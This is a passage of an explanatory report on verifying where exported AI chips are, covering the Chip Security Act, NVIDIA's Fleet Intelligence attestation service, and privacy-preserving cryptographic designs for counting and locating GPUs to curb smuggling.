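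The signing function could be in software, firmware or hardware. According to R Street Institute, CSET found software the cheapest and least secure option and hardware the most secure, but new hardware would not help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. Some chips covered by the export controls lack the protected area that firmware signing would require.

CSET suggests that BIS should at first let companies choose any method that meets the criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a specific one. It recommends more firmly that a single organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. If this duty passed to each new owner, a smuggler who bought the chip would be responsible for reporting the smuggling. The organisation could be BIS, the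 chip's designer or a trusted third party.

The researchers also recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, because a manufacturer would have a conflict of interest: it could lose sales by reporting its customers' missing chips. In NVIDIA's attestation service, by contrast, the company that sells the chip also checks it. The third party would still need the manufacturer's certificates to recognise the chips, and it would build up a record of where each chip had been.

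CSET supports the idea with reservations. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen think location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading the checks, but that the debate has paid too little attention to the shortcomings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate and Bill Huizenga in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

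*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary must require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern, as far as is practicable with existing techniques. A separate rule must require companies to tell BIS when the mechanism can't verify this or when there is evidence of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs.

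A chip security mechanism need not involve the chip at all. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a revised text that he offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, includes these options:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be
- regular "attestations" that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the secretary considers reliable
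- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server

In the second of these, an attestation is a company's assurance, not a signature from a chip. The Commerce Department can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so an exporter might never have to use pings.

The June text is weaker than the committee's in two places. It requires mechanisms only to the extent consistent with the secretary's own recommendations, and it makes the duty to report failures to BIS optional. It also lets the secretary waive any requirement that places an undue burden on American competitiveness, subject to further conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress. Its deadlines are as follows:

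| Step | Deadline in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days after the Act becomes law |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required on exported chips | One year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years |
| Requirement to add stronger mechanisms, if the secretary wants one | Within two years of that assessment |

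If the Act became law in December 2026, the first requirement would therefore take effect by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until about the end of 2030. Rehman points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that the government could introduce in about a year, which suggests that the longer deadline is realistic.

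The June text directs the secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing the stronger mechanisms. For the first set of rules, it calls for consultation with privacy experts, guidance on sharing information securely, and flexibility in countries with their own data laws. It also applies an existing provision of export law that shields certain information from public disclosure, which protects a company's records from its competitors but not from the American government.

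The secretary may also keep a record of the location and current end-user of every covered chip abroad. To maintain the record, the secretary can demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips. The committee's version includes a similar power, according to Rehman. The clause in the June text sets no limit on how long the government may keep the information.

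The Act doesn't direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware, but that doesn't mean that it forbids these measures.

In early December 2026, it was still undecided whether the Act would become law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House had passed its version of the bill by October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support makes their inclusion more likely, but members of his committee were still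 pressing for it that day.

### The dispute over feasibility and risk

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, has opposed the Act from early on. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of the technology before any legislation. They argued that tracking could cost too much and still fail. In March 2026 the association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

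Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA was more positive in private, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said NVIDIA's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions they reacted along the lines of "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster's account should carry limited weight because he wants the Act to pass and it is the only evidence of what the representatives said.

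Public evidence supports him, at least on whether a chip can do this. Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100s, using servers they rented from Google. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key. NVIDIA now offers its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence.

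A demonstration doesn't show that the method would work for hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want to defeat it. Opponents say that changing a chip's architecture takes two or three years. Supporters reply that a firmware update would be enough, and IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The association can fairly call a worldwide system "untested", but "infeasible" looks much harder to defend.

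Some critics doubt that knowing a chip's location would be useful, even if the location were accurate. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, but a less persuasive one to using location to detect chips that have left Singapore, which is what the sponsors mainly want.

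In a commentary, the R Street Institute warns that the system would give hackers two new targets. One is the landmark network, which an attacker could flood with traffic or mislead by manipulating delays. The other is the protected part of the chip, which would need a path to the network. The institute argues that this path would defeat the purpose of the protected area.

A location check could go through the host computer, as ordinary attestation does, without giving the landmark server access to the customer's data. But new firmware can contain new bugs, and a flaw in code that runs on every exported GPU would affect many customers. An attack on the landmark servers would be less serious, unless the government required chips to pass the check in order to run.

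Other opponents worry about losing sales, because foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its position to an American organisation and may turn to Huawei or another Chinese maker. Transformer notes that Chinese chips remain far behind in quality and quantity, which limits this risk for now. Chow reports that Beijing has denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains.

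Supporters deny that the Act would create a surveillance system. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that government agencies would get no live feed. That may be how the system would normally work, but the June text also allows the commerce secretary to compile a central record. The fund's assurance therefore depends on the secretary choosing not to use that power.

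Rehman, by contrast, criticises the Act as too weak. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring missing chips back for the day, or borrow others. Rehman wants random or very short-notice inspections and a compulsory record of every exported chip.

### Four things a government may want to know

"Tracking" covers several tasks, though supporters and critics often discuss it as one. If an exporter sends 1,000 GPUs to Malaysia, for example, the American government could ask four different questions about them, each requiring different information.

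| Aim | Question | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | How many of the 1,000 are still answering? | Proof that each answer comes from a different genuine GPU |
| Confirm a region | Are the GPUs that answer in or near Malaysia? | A fast signed answer from each GPU |
| Name a missing chip | Which GPUs did not answer? | The key of every GPU in the shipment |
| Trace its buyers | Who has owned the missing GPUs? | Sales records that identify each GPU |

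A count would help the government measure smuggling. If 960 of the 1,000 GPUs responded, officials would know that 40 were missing without needing their serial numbers. Counts from many shipments would replace some of the guesswork in the current estimates, though officials would still have to work out how many of the missing GPUs had simply broken.

Another aim is to confirm which region the 960 GPUs are in. A plain count can't do this, because it would include a GPU whether it responded from Indonesia or from China. The government wouldn't need the serial number here either, provided that no GPU could respond for another. The Act's basic requirement, reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a country of concern, is mostly about this aim.

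To name the 40 missing GPUs, the checker needs a list of all 1,000 and a way to match each answer to an entry. Per-device certificates are most useful for this matching. If police find a rack of GPUs in Hong Kong, they can compare the GPUs' keys with the list and show which shipment the GPUs came from. CSET's plan for a central organisation that knows where each chip should be requires such a list.

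Most chips that don't respond to a check may not have been smuggled. Suppose a country has 100,000 exported GPUs, of which smugglers have taken 500, and 1% of the rest are offline for repairs or other ordinary reasons. The check would flag 500 smuggled GPUs and 995 others, so only about a third of the leads would be good. Identifying the individual chips would help separate the two groups. If 500 of the flagged GPUs came from one order and stopped responding in the same week, investigators could start with that order.

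A ping can't identify a chip's buyer, so the government needs someone to report each sale. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and transfer of ownership. Smugglers would not report their sales, so the trail would stop at the last owner on record. Investigators could ask that owner who bought the chips.

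## How did NVIDIA's monitoring service become a condition for some customers?

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional software for monitoring GPUs. Within a year, the company announced that many cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. On NVIDIA's newer chips, the service checks each GPU's identity every day, whether or not anyone wants confidential computing, and the result goes to NVIDIA.

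### From an offer to a requirement

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced a service that data-centre operators could install to track the power use, temperature and errors of their GPUs. NVIDIA presented the service as a maintenance tool and repeated what it had told China during the H20 dispute, that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On a sign-up page for early users, NVIDIA called the product GPU Health and already listed attestation as a feature.

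Reuters reported at the time that the software could also show which country a chip was in. According to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025), it would do this by measuring the delay in messages between the GPUs and NVIDIA's servers, at first only for Blackwell chips. Newsroom America notes that NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

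The general release followed in May 2026. The service is free and available to owners and operators of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and to cloud tenants.

By early November, NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, was no longer optional for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Providers that refused could presumably still buy GPUs.

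On 30 November NVIDIA went further and said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also promised to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPUs worldwide. Those rules, issued earlier that month, require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

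The timing suggests political pressure played a large part. Congress was due to begin questioning Jensen Huang the next day about smuggling and about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. American officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Huang told senators he did not believe this. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the new measures were a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

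It is unclear when the requirement takes effect or what NVIDIA will do to a provider that ignores it. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling it GPUs, which would matter a great deal to a growing company but wouldn't affect the GPUs it already has. Some sellers seem ready to comply. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that honest customers in the region now faced another layer of checks.

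### One server's data

Say the hospital's cloud company is a neocloud in Malaysia and has just installed a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. The server joins Fleet Intelligence as follows:

1. The company applies for the service, and NVIDIA reviews the application. NVIDIA's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* describes this step, which means that NVIDIA decides who may use the tool as well as who must.
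2. An administrator installs a program called the agent on the server and gives it an enrolment token, a kind of password, from the company's NVIDIA account. The server should appear on the company's online dashboard within about five minutes.
3. The agent collects telemetry, which is routine data about the machine's condition, and sends it to NVIDIA.
4. Every day, or when someone asks, the agent obtains evidence from each GPU. The GPU signs it under its per-device certificate.
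5. The evidence goes to NRAS, NVIDIA's remote attestation service, for checking.
6. NRAS reports a pass or fail to the Fleet Intelligence service, and the company can see the result on its dashboard.

The result goes first to NVIDIA, whereas in ordinary attestation it goes to a customer's key server. The cloud company that supplies the machine can also read the result.

According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a guide for several versions of Linux, attestation in Fleet Intelligence is for systems outside confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA could therefore learn more from attestation than before, when a GPU's identity normally reached NRAS because somebody wanted to protect secret data. A neocloud whose tenants never ask for confidential computing would have sent NVIDIA no attestation data, but under the new requirement its Blackwell GPUs would send NVIDIA their identities every day.

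Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but can't attest them, even though NRAS can check them. For Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA has to rely on the agent's reports, which are not signed with a key inside the chip.

Daily checks would also produce a much fuller history than occasional ones. A server with eight GPUs would generate 2,920 signed reports a year. If the server moved to another country and resumed operating, its record would have a gap about as long as the journey.

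### What the agent collects

NVIDIA's documentation, published with the agent's code (NVIDIA 2026), lists the main measurements. The agent reads the GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, memory use, errors and utilisation (the share of time the chip is busy). It also reads processor, disk and network activity, driver versions and information about containers, the packages in which many programs run, from the rest of the server. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a manual for the agent, says the agent can also display the server's permanent identifiers and network interfaces.

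This data doesn't include the hospital's patient records or a model's weights, but an observer can learn more about the work on a GPU from its utilisation than from attestation evidence. An example configuration published by NVIDIA collects data every two minutes. If 1,000 GPUs ran at nearly full load for 30 days and all went idle in the same hour, an observer could reasonably guess that someone had finished a training run of about 720,000 GPU-hours.

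The data are also commercially sensitive because they show how much of its capacity a neocloud uses, and NVIDIA itself offers GPU computing through DGX Cloud. Operators can switch off individual measurements in the agent's settings, but NVIDIA may not allow a provider that is required to take part to switch off many of them.

The customer's authorised staff see the data on a dashboard that runs on NVIDIA's cloud platform. NVIDIA keeps the data on its servers for 365 days by default, according to its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, but the customer can change this period. NVIDIA also uses fault data from all its customers to improve the service. In its post announcing the 2026 general release, it said it would gather "anonymous signals" about errors to help predict failures.

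### How well the service can locate a GPU

NVIDIA has up to three clues to a GPU's location: the operator's own label, the network address and the delay.

The operator labels each server's location by assigning it to a "compute zone", which can stand for a data centre, a state or a country. These labels help a company keep track of its own machines, but they are weak evidence against smuggling because a dishonest operator can assign a server in Shanghai to a zone called "Malaysia".

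The operator can hide the network address by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, which the settings allow.

Delay is harder to fake, but the measuring server has to be near the GPU's claimed location. If NVIDIA measured only from San Francisco, a GPU in Shanghai, about 9,900 km away, could appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 13,600 km away. Its owner would only have to delay each response by about 37 milliseconds, the time a signal in optical fibre takes to travel the extra 3,700 km and back. This would not work with a server in Singapore, because a GPU in Malaysia can respond to it faster than any GPU in Shanghai can.

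Which message NVIDIA times also matters, because timing the agent's ordinary messages shows where the agent is, not where the GPU is. A smuggler could run the agent on a cheap computer in Malaysia and have it fetch the evidence from a GPU in Shanghai. The GPU would sign a new nonce with its own key, and NRAS would accept the evidence.

To rule this out, NVIDIA would have to time the signed answer itself, as in the ping-based checks that some lawmakers want. An attestation report may be too slow for that. If producing and sending one took half a second, the formula *d* ≤ 100*t* km would give a maximum distance of 50,000 km, more than the Earth's circumference. NVIDIA's guides to the agent and the dashboard don't mention the delay measurement, so outsiders can't tell how well it deals with either problem.

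The service therefore provides good evidence of which Blackwell GPU signed a report, and weaker evidence of where that GPU was.

### What the open code can show

NVIDIA's main assurances about the agent are that it only reads data, that anyone can inspect its code, and that it can't change how a GPU operates. Customers can test much of this by reading the source, building the program themselves, and using its offline mode to write the collected data to a file. A programmer who found no instruction for disabling a GPU could be fairly confident that this version of the agent can't disable one.

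That confidence doesn't extend to all the software on the server. The agent depends on other NVIDIA packages, and the installation guide lists one with "proprietary" in its name. A later version of the agent could also behave differently, so someone would have to inspect each update before installing it.

Customers also cannot learn from the client's code what happens on NVIDIA's servers. They can confirm that a temperature reading leaves the machine, but not how long NVIDIA keeps it, which employees can see it, whether NVIDIA compares it with sales records or whether a government receives a copy. NVIDIA can also measure network delay and record network addresses without special code in the agent, because the connection itself exposes both. If NVIDIA removes customers' names from the fault data after receiving it, customers have to take its word for that too.

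The agent's openness also makes enforcement harder, because a dishonest operator can alter it to send false temperatures and utilisation figures. The operator can't forge the GPU's signed evidence without the GPU's key, so the lack of attestation on Hopper GPUs is a serious gap.

The claim that there is no shutdown function is plausible. If so, NVIDIA couldn't switch off smuggled GPUs that it found in China through the service, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out. It could still revoke the GPUs' certificates, but that would matter only to people who check the certificates.

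In the H20 dispute, NVIDIA contrasted kill switches with optional software that the user controls. This argument about consent has since weakened. A neocloud can still remove the agent with a single command, but it may now lose its supply of GPUs if it does.

### Use in government audits

Stanciuc reports that BIS, the export-control agency, uses records from Fleet Intelligence in its audits. It is less clear whether NVIDIA or its customers give BIS the records. Customers can download an inventory report from the dashboard as a spreadsheet that includes the current result of each integrity check.

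An auditor could treat a recent pass on a Blackwell GPU in such a report as strong evidence that the chip exists and that the operator can still reach it, but the compute zone listed beside it is only the operator's statement. The default retention period could also be too short, since an investigator who learned of a diversion 18 months later would find the first six months of records gone.

The tool won't show the auditor who is renting the GPUs. Martin's account, in which it verifies customers' products, fits the documentation better than that of *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), which describes it as a way to verify the identity and location of the chips' users. BIS would need the neocloud's customer records to find out whether a Chinese developer is using a GPU in Malaysia.

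NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025. NVIDIA's figure presumably includes Hopper GPUs that the service can't attest, and it is unclear whether it includes any of the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that NVIDIA runs in DGX Cloud. NVIDIA also plans to keep visiting customers' sites to confirm its products are still there.

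### A smuggler who never installs the agent

A GPU works normally without the Fleet Intelligence agent, so a smuggler can leave the agent uninstalled and send the service no data. NVIDIA can only notice that a GPU it sold has not appeared in the service.

If enrolment is compulsory, a GPU's absence from the service is stronger evidence that it was smuggled. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 exported GPUs, smugglers have 100 and never enrol them. If honest owners voluntarily enrol 5% of their GPUs, 9,405 of theirs are missing from the service along with the 100 smuggled ones, so about 1 missing GPU in 95 is smuggled. If a requirement raises honest owners' enrolment to 98%, only 198 of their GPUs are missing, and about 1 missing GPU in 3 is smuggled.

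To use this, NVIDIA needs a list of the GPUs that each neocloud should have. It sells many of its chips to computer makers, so it may not know where each one went. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so a university, distributor or shell company that buys servers and ships them on does not have to enrol them.

Huang described the same weakness to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), he says that NVIDIA sells chips to companies that build computers, which then go to data centres or clouds, and that there are "sources of leakages" along the way. He argued that NVIDIA could comply fully with the law and still need to work with the government to protect the whole chain. Fleet Intelligence collects data only after an operator at the end of that chain has received a server and installed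 the agent.

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked an earlier assurance from Huang at the hearing. She said he had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, some of which had since reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were that day. Daily attestation would reveal much sooner that a group of enrolled GPUs had stopped responding, but GPUs in Shanghai could still pass if their new owner relayed the evidence through a computer in Malaysia.

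## Can regulators get what they need without a register of every chip?

A regulator can count exported chips and confirm roughly where they are without learning which chip is which. But someone needs a list of all the chips to identify a missing one. The government doesn't have to hold that list, and whoever does could keep it sealed until a count shows that chips are missing.

A government register would be most useful for inspections. Avellar proposes that BIS, the US export-control agency, keep a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. BIS could then pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to bring a chip back from China. If smugglers had taken 60 chips out of 10,000, a request for 100 chips would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and a request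 for 300 would have an 84% chance.

Avellar expects these requests to add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, which seems optimistic. In the study Avellar cites, operators replaced about 0.45% of their GPUs a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year, so a request for 100 chips would more than triple its usual number of swaps.

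### Five designs and four aims

The government wants to count the chips, confirm their region, identify the missing ones and trace their buyers. Per-device certificates can meet the first three aims, but tracing buyers also requires sales records.

NVIDIA could run the checks itself. It already has the certificates and knows the first buyer of many of its chips, but it has the conflict of interest that led CSET to recommend an independent body. That body would need the certificates from NVIDIA, but not the buyers' names. If 60 of 10,000 chips stopped responding, it could send NVIDIA their certificates and ask who bought them. NVIDIA would not receive the locations of the other 9,940 chips, and the independent body would not receive their buyers' names, although it could often guess a chip's owner from its network address.

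Group signatures with an opening authority suit these aims badly, because one chip could sign in place of all the others. The authority could open all the signatures and count the signers, but it would then have built the register that the anonymous signatures were meant to avoid. Missing chips leave no signatures to open, so to name the 60 missing chips, the authority would have to identify all 9,940 that signed and subtract them from the list of members. Opening is more useful when a chip signs but something is wrong, for instance when it is in a country where it isn't licensed to be.

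The regulator can count chips without identifying them by using monthly pseudonyms, a form of direct anonymous attestation. Each chip has one pseudonym per month, so repeated attestations from the same chip that month count only once.

A zero-knowledge proof can show a single fact about a chip, for example that it has an export licence or is in Malaysia. To prove it is licensed, a chip could show that its key is on a list of licensed keys without revealing which one. With 10,000 keys arranged in a Merkle tree, the proof would cover a chain of 14 hashes. But unless the proof also includes a pseudonym, one chip could again respond on behalf of many.

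The table assumes that a trusted server times every answer and that nobody has extracted a chip's key.

| Design | Count the chips | Confirm a region | Name a missing chip | Trace its buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named certificates, held by the maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | The first buyer, and later ones if sellers report them |
| Named certificates, held by an independent body | Yes | Yes | Yes, by certificate | Only with sales records from the maker and resellers |
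| Group signatures with opening | Only by opening every signature | Yes, for each answer | Only by opening every signature | Only after naming the chip |
| Monthly pseudonyms | Yes | Yes | No | Only after an inspector or owner supplies the serial number |
| Zero-knowledge proof of licence or region | Not without a pseudonym | Yes, if the proof covers the region | No | No |

### A count of 10,000 chips

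Suppose exporters have sent 10,000 licensed chips to South-East Asia, and the regulator wants to count them every month. The hypothetical scheme below combines anonymous signatures with the ping-based check, which no published export-control proposal appears to do.

1. Before export, each chip joins the group of licensed chips and receives an anonymous credential. The issuer records that 10,000 chips have joined.
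2. On 1 January, every landmark server starts to use the same basename, "export check, January 2027".
3. A landmark sends each chip a nonce. The chip signs it anonymously and includes its pseudonym for that basename, and the landmark times the answer.
4. At the end of the month, the landmarks combine their lists, remove duplicates and count the pseudonyms.

They find 9,940 different pseudonyms. The regulator now knows that 60 chips were silent, but not which ones, because it has never seen the pseudonyms those chips would have used.

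Some of the 60 may have broken. At the replacement rate in Avellar's source, about 45 of 10,000 chips would fail each year, so 60 failures over 16 months would not be suspicious, though 60 in a single month would be. The regulator has to lower the expected total as chips fail, and it may want to see the dead chips, since a smuggler could report healthy ones as broken.

The basename changes in February, and so does every pseudonym. If 60 chips fail to report again, the regulator can't tell whether they are the same 60. With named certificates, it could distinguish chips that disappeared for good from those offline for a month. Quarterly pseudonyms would help, but the regulator could then follow each chip for three months instead of one.

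To identify the chips that didn't report, the regulator has to ask the owners or send inspectors. An honest owner knows which of its machines were off and can supply their serial numbers. Inspectors can read the serial numbers of the chips they find and compare them with the maker's list of all 10,000. So the regulator needs the maker's list only when a count falls short.

Inspecting every site to find 60 chips would be expensive. The regulator could narrow the search by creating a separate group for each shipment. Say there are 20 shipments of 500 chips each. If 19 are complete and one has only 440 pseudonyms, the inspectors can start with a single buyer. Each chip would then be hidden among 500 chips instead of 10,000, which reduces its anonymity from 13.3 bits to 9. That seems worthwhile, because investigators mostly want to know which buyer is short of chips, and the export licence already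 gives the buyer's name.

Serial numbers on labels aren't conclusive because labels can be copied. According to Avellar, prosecutors in a 2026 indictment allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro put copied labels on dummy servers to replace machines already shipped to China. Avellar suggests confirming labels with attestation from a chip that is switched on. Under the monthly scheme, an inspector could detect a dummy by asking each chip to sign again with January's basename and looking for its pseudonym in January's list.

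A count may not satisfy the law. Huizenga's June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", which seems to require an answer about each product. But it also accepts periodic assurances that all the chips are accounted for, which a complete count would support.

### Speed and network addresses

Anonymous signatures may be too slow for a ping-based check. Akama and colleagues built a similar system to limit how often people use a website, with a pseudonym that changes each period. It sends 679 bytes and takes 0.32 seconds from start to finish. The amount of data would be manageable, since 10,000 chips would send only 6.8 megabytes a month. But the ping check allows for up to 100 km of distance per millisecond of response time, so an answer that takes 320 milliseconds could come from 32,000 km away, farther apart than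 any two places on Earth.

In the zero-knowledge proofs behind these signatures, the chip can do most of the computation before it receives the nonce, including choosing its random numbers and doing the slow exponentiations. It then needs only a hash and some quick arithmetic to finish the signature. This should take very little time, but someone would have to build it on a GPU and measure it to be sure.

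Network addresses are harder to deal with. Catarineu and colleagues designed their anonymous reporting system for use with Tor, which hides a sender's address by relaying messages through several computers. In their tests, 95% of messages arrived within 4 seconds. If a landmark waited 4 seconds for a chip's reply, the delay would show only that the chip was within 400,000 km, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth.

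The landmark therefore has to contact the site more or less directly, so its operator will usually see the site's network address. If 500 pseudonyms come from the same address every month, the operator can be fairly sure that they belong to the same 500 chips. Monthly pseudonyms are much less effective at hiding a company's whole fleet than at hiding individual chips.

One remedy would be to divide the work between two organisations. The chip could encrypt its pseudonym so that the landmark's operator couldn't read it. The landmark would time the answer and forward it, with the region but not the address, to a separate organisation, which would decrypt and count the pseudonyms. This would work only if the two organisations didn't compare records.

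### Copied keys and stolen chips

All the landmarks have to use the same basename. If the landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore each used a different one, a chip in southern Malaysia could answer both quickly enough to pass. Its two pseudonyms would not match, so the regulator would count it twice, and a smuggler could use the extra count to hide a missing chip. With a shared basename, both answers contain the same pseudonym.

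A shared basename can also expose a copied key. Suppose landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, about 1,200 km apart, receive answers signed under the same pseudonym within the same minute, and each answer takes 4 milliseconds. The signer would have to be within 400 km of both cities, which is impossible, so at least two devices must have the key. If the two answers arrived three weeks apart, the owner might have moved the chip.

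As with named certificates, a smuggler who extracted the keys from 60 chips could use a computer in Malaysia to answer for them, so all 10,000 pseudonyms would still arrive. Tee and Happel's physical fingerprints could help with both designs, but a fingerprint identifies a chip just as a certificate does, so using one would end the chip's anonymity.

Blocking a stolen chip is harder with pseudonyms. If an owner reports a stolen chip's serial number, NVIDIA can revoke that chip's named certificate. Adding the chip to an anonymous revocation list requires either its secret key or one of its past signatures. The regulator may have the stolen chip's January signature, but it doesn't know which of the 9,940 signatures that is.

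The owner could save a signature from each chip, labelled with the chip's serial number. If a chip were stolen, the regulator could then put its signature on an EPID-style revocation list. Alternatively, the regulator could keep a list of approved chips. Whoever maintained that list could look up the stolen chip by serial number and leave its key off next month's list. This requires no secret or past signature, but it requires a register of every chip's key.

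If police find the chip, they can read its serial number and ask the maker who bought it. They could also have the chip sign with the basenames of past months. If its signatures matched a pseudonym near Kuala Lumpur in March but none in April, the chip probably left Malaysia around then. The maker could prevent such searches by programming its chips not to sign with old basenames, which would also protect honest owners.

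### Published designs

Recent designs hide a machine's exact location more often than its identity. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is an early draft for an internet standard, written by engineers at companies including JPMorgan Chase, Intel and Oracle. It proposes a way for a server to prove that it is in an approved zone. The server can provide either its coordinates or a zero-knowledge proof that the coordinates are inside the zone.

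But every bundle of evidence also contains the full public attestation key of the server's TPM, so anyone who receives two bundles can tell whether they came from the same machine, unless it has changed keys in between. The draft says a hash protects the device's identity, but the hash hides details such as a mobile modem's serial number, not the TPM key. The design also has a central registry of accepted keys, with each machine's hardware identity and status. A bank that wants to confirm that its own data stayed in Germany may be happy with that, but a country that doesn't want foreigners to identify its servers would not be.

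The proof is also reliable only if the coordinates are accurate. In *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs*, Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues show how someone can prove that a position is inside a region and choose how large an area to reveal. The proof can confirm that a pair of coordinates is in Malaysia, but not that the GPU is at those coordinates. Krishnan and colleagues get the position from a satellite receiver or a mobile network, and assume that another system protects the sensor from tampering.

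Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Private Proofs of When and Where*, start from the timing of signals instead, which is closer to a ping. They give export controls as one possible use, for example to prove that a GPU is in an American data centre without saying which one. The main steps are as follows:

1. The device chooses a secret encryption key and commits to it, so that it can't switch to another key later.
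2. Verifiers in several places send out a stream of challenges that covers every permitted place and time.
3. The device answers as if it were in all of those places at once. Only the answer for its true position is real, and the rest are dummies. All of them are encrypted, so they look alike.
4. Later, the device proves in zero knowledge that one of the hidden answers is valid and belongs to a place inside the region.

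The device can also prove where it was in the past. An owner could have its GPUs make these commitments every day and produce a proof only if an investigator asked for one.

The method is far from practical use. The researchers assume that signals travel at a constant speed and that everyone knows the time and their own position exactly, neither of which is true on the internet. They also assume that the verifiers follow the rules, even if they are curious. Most importantly, cryptographers have proved that several cheats working together can defeat any such scheme that uses only ordinary signals. Girish and colleagues mainly rely on quantum signals, which nobody can copy, but even this works only if the cheats share a limited amount of quantum entanglement.

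An ordinary, non-quantum version is secure only against a single cheat. A smuggled GPU whose key is still locked inside it counts as one, since no other device can answer for it, but a smuggler who has copied the key to several computers is more like a group of cheats. So for an ordinary data centre, even this sophisticated design depends on the chip protecting its key.

*Penrose* (2025) cites earlier work on anonymous attestation, but it is a privacy-preserving system for measuring the performance of GPUs in use, not for export control.

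Regulators could instead have the chip enforce the rules. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to AI chips, so that countries could verify an agreement and have the chips comply with it automatically. The design would be open source and meant to resist tampering, even by governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because the chip's location would no longer matter. The regulator would need less information about each chip but would have far more control over it. Owners who fear a kill switch are therefore unlikely to prefer this approach to a register.

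Published estimates differ on how soon even the simpler checks could start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years for ping-based tracking, while Avellar lists it among the methods the government could introduce in about a year.

### The Clipper chip

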